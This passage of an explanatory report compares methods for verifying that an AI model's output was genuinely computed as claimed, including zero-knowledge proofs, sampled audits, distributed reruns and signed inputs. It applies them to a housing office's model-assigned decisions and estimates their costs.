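Checking a result can take less work than computing it. For example, multiplying two matrices A and B with 5,120 rows and columns takes about 134 billion multiplications. To check a claimed product C, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers v and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes about 79 million. If C is wrong, the two will almost certainly differ. Proof systems make random checks of this general kind on every step of the model. In Solberg's analysis of Sable, a false proof has about a one in 10^31 chance of passing.

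These systems calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime. If the prime were 7, the sum 3 + 5 would equal 1, and a cheating provider could pass off 1 as the correct answer. Sable's prime is about two billion, and the system enforces limits on every number to keep sums from wrapping around.

Ordinary floating-point arithmetic doesn't fit this scheme, so Sable replaces the model with an integer version that defines every rounding step exactly. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version and the 16-bit original agree on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Because the two versions could give different labels, the housing office would have to make the decision with the integer version rather than add a proof to a decision made on an ordinary engine.

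Proofs have become much faster to produce. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Sable takes 92.5 seconds for the 32-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens, on one GPU and for 6.4 cents, though it used a faster GPU and, unlike zkLLM, doesn't hide the weights. Producing Sable's proof takes about 50 times as long as running the model, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, with reported slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times.

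At Sable's speed, one GPU could prove all 300 of the office's daily decisions in 7.7 hours for about $19. Each proof is 135 megabytes, so a day's proofs would fill about 40 gigabytes. Proving four applications together lowers the cost to 4.4 cents per application, but whoever checks the proof then has to see all four.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system for much larger models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. Solberg, who developed the competing system, reports that FlashProve handles a model that has 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve proves 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds. By default, each proof covers only the most probable token after the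 prompt, and the system doesn't check random sampling. It therefore couldn't prove the housing label, which the office sampled at temperature 1.

*FlashProve-Next*, by an independent researcher, does cover random sampling and hides the operator's prompt. Its main reported proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the zero-knowledge argument is still unresolved.

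A commitment to the weights is useful even if the model is secret. The provider publishes the commitment once, and zero-knowledge proofs then show that every applicant's label came from the same weights. This prevents the provider from secretly using a different model for one applicant, although applicants still can't test the model for bias themselves. Sable isn't suitable for this, because each of its proofs reveals a small random part of the encoded weights. Someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the whole model, and the housing office would produce that many in 63 working days.

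When the weights are public, there is nothing secret to leak, and anyone can recompute the commitment from the download. But an auditor who has a GPU and the prompt doesn't need the proof, because they can rerun the integer version and get the same bits with about a fiftieth of the computation a proof takes. A proof is mainly useful to people who can't run the model, such as an applicant's adviser with an ordinary laptop.

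### Auditing a random sample

If the main worry is a provider that cuts costs on many requests, proving a random sample of answers is enough. In the method proposed by Guo and colleagues, the provider commits to a full-precision version of its model, which it can keep secret. For each answer, it stores the leading logits behind every token and sends the user a commitment to them. The logits take up about 1 kilobyte per token for the largest open models.

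An auditor sends requests that look like ordinary ones and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. The provider then recomputes the same text with the full-precision weights and proves how far the resulting probabilities p are from the committed ones q. One measure is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

If the housing labels had probabilities of 51.6% and 48.4% in one version and 50% each in the other, the distance between them would be 0.016. In honest runs of Llama 3 70B, only 0.017% of tokens had a distance above 0.1. The share rose to 1.7% when the provider used 8-bit precision and to 11% when it substituted the 8-billion-parameter model.

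A single audit usually misses 8-bit precision. Depending on the model and task, it caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of such answers, with an estimated false alarm rate below one in 100,000. But the chances add up over many audits. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit catches 1% of those, the chance of catching it at least once in 3,000 audits is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.01)^3000 ≈ 95%

Storing and committing to the logits reduced the server's throughput by 1% or less. An audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference, because Guo and colleagues computed the proofs in an enclave on an ordinary processor. The method avoids GPU enclaves, but this version still relies on trusted hardware.

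Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider wants to save money and cheats on at least 10% of requests. An official who falsifies one refusal doesn't fit that description. An auditor who sampled 3,000 of the office's 75,000 decisions in a year would have a 4% chance of including that refusal. If the applicant complained, the auditor could still check whether the label follows from the stored logits and the seed. The logits for a one-word label take up about a kilobyte, so the office could easily keep them until the deadline for a challenge.

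*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses reruns by other people to check outputs on networks where strangers rent out their GPUs. A randomly chosen group of verifiers feeds the prompt and output through the model in one pass and compares some of the internal values with those from the original run, allowing for rounding. Each verifier commits to its result before anyone reveals theirs, so they can't copy each other.

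A verifiable random function chooses the verifiers. It produces a random-looking number along with a proof that its owner computed the number correctly, so the owner can't pick a convenient one. A dispute goes to a second random group. The design assumes that a majority of all verifiers in the network are honest.

Wang and colleagues report that verification takes about 1% as much computation as inference, because verifiers can check a long answer in one pass. That saving doesn't apply to a one-word label after a 4,000-token prompt, so each verifier would do about as much work as the original server. The verifiers would also have to read the applicant's financial details, which makes the method a poor fit for the housing office.

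### Genuine inputs

Replays, attestations and proofs don't check whether the information in the prompt is true. If an official had changed the applicant's income to €2,500 before the run, the model would have processed the false figure correctly and every check on the computation would pass.

If the applicant's receipt from the portal includes a hash of the submitted files, an auditor can confirm that the office used the same files, and then repeat the text extraction to check the income. An employer could sign its payslips, and the authority that sets the income limit could sign each version of the rules with its start date. These signatures would show who issued a document, but an employer can still sign a payslip with a mistake in it.

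Solberg warns that if a server adds hidden text before the user's prompt, the resulting proof applies to the longer prompt rather than the one the user wrote. An applicant who checks a proof therefore also needs the office's system prompt.

### Which methods the housing office needs

The table compares the methods by what an auditor gains and what each one costs.

| Method | Claim it supports | Cost | What the auditor must trust | Needs public weights? |
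|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hash chain with a witness | Nobody altered the record | Negligible | The witness | No |
| Public append-only log | Nobody altered or removed a published record | 544 bytes to prove that a record is in the log | That readers compare roots | No |
| Second writer | Nothing is missing | Another organisation's time | The second writer's accuracy and independence | No |
| Seed from a public random number | Nobody chose the seed | A short wait for the number | The source of the number and whoever assigns case numbers | No |
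| Trusted hardware | The stated computation ran | About 20% more computation | The manufacturer, the program and the machine's physical security | No |
| Sable | The stated computation ran, in an integer version | 41–50 times inference for its main model | The mathematics and the proof software | Yes |
| FlashProve | The model's most probable token was the stated one | 70–95 times inference | The mathematics and the proof software | No |
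| IMMACULATE | The provider doesn't cheat on many requests | Up to 1% of throughput, plus the audits | The auditor, and the enclave used for the proofs | No |
| VeriLLM | The stated computation ran, within a tolerance | About 1% of inference for long outputs | A majority of the verifiers | Yes |
| Signed source documents | The inputs were genuine | Depends on the issuers | The issuers | No |

Since the housing office uses an open-weight model, it doesn't need the computationally demanding proofs. It could take case numbers from a portal run by another department, publish the hash of each prompt and configuration, and derive the seed from a beacon. It would then run the model on an engine that repeats its own results exactly, and add the record's hash to a public log. An auditor with access to the full record could check the computation by rerunning it.

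The office would still need someone outside it to count the runs, because an official could run the model privately before committing to a prompt. A hosting provider's billing log could provide that count. If the office ran the model on its own server, another department would have to control the machine and keep the log.
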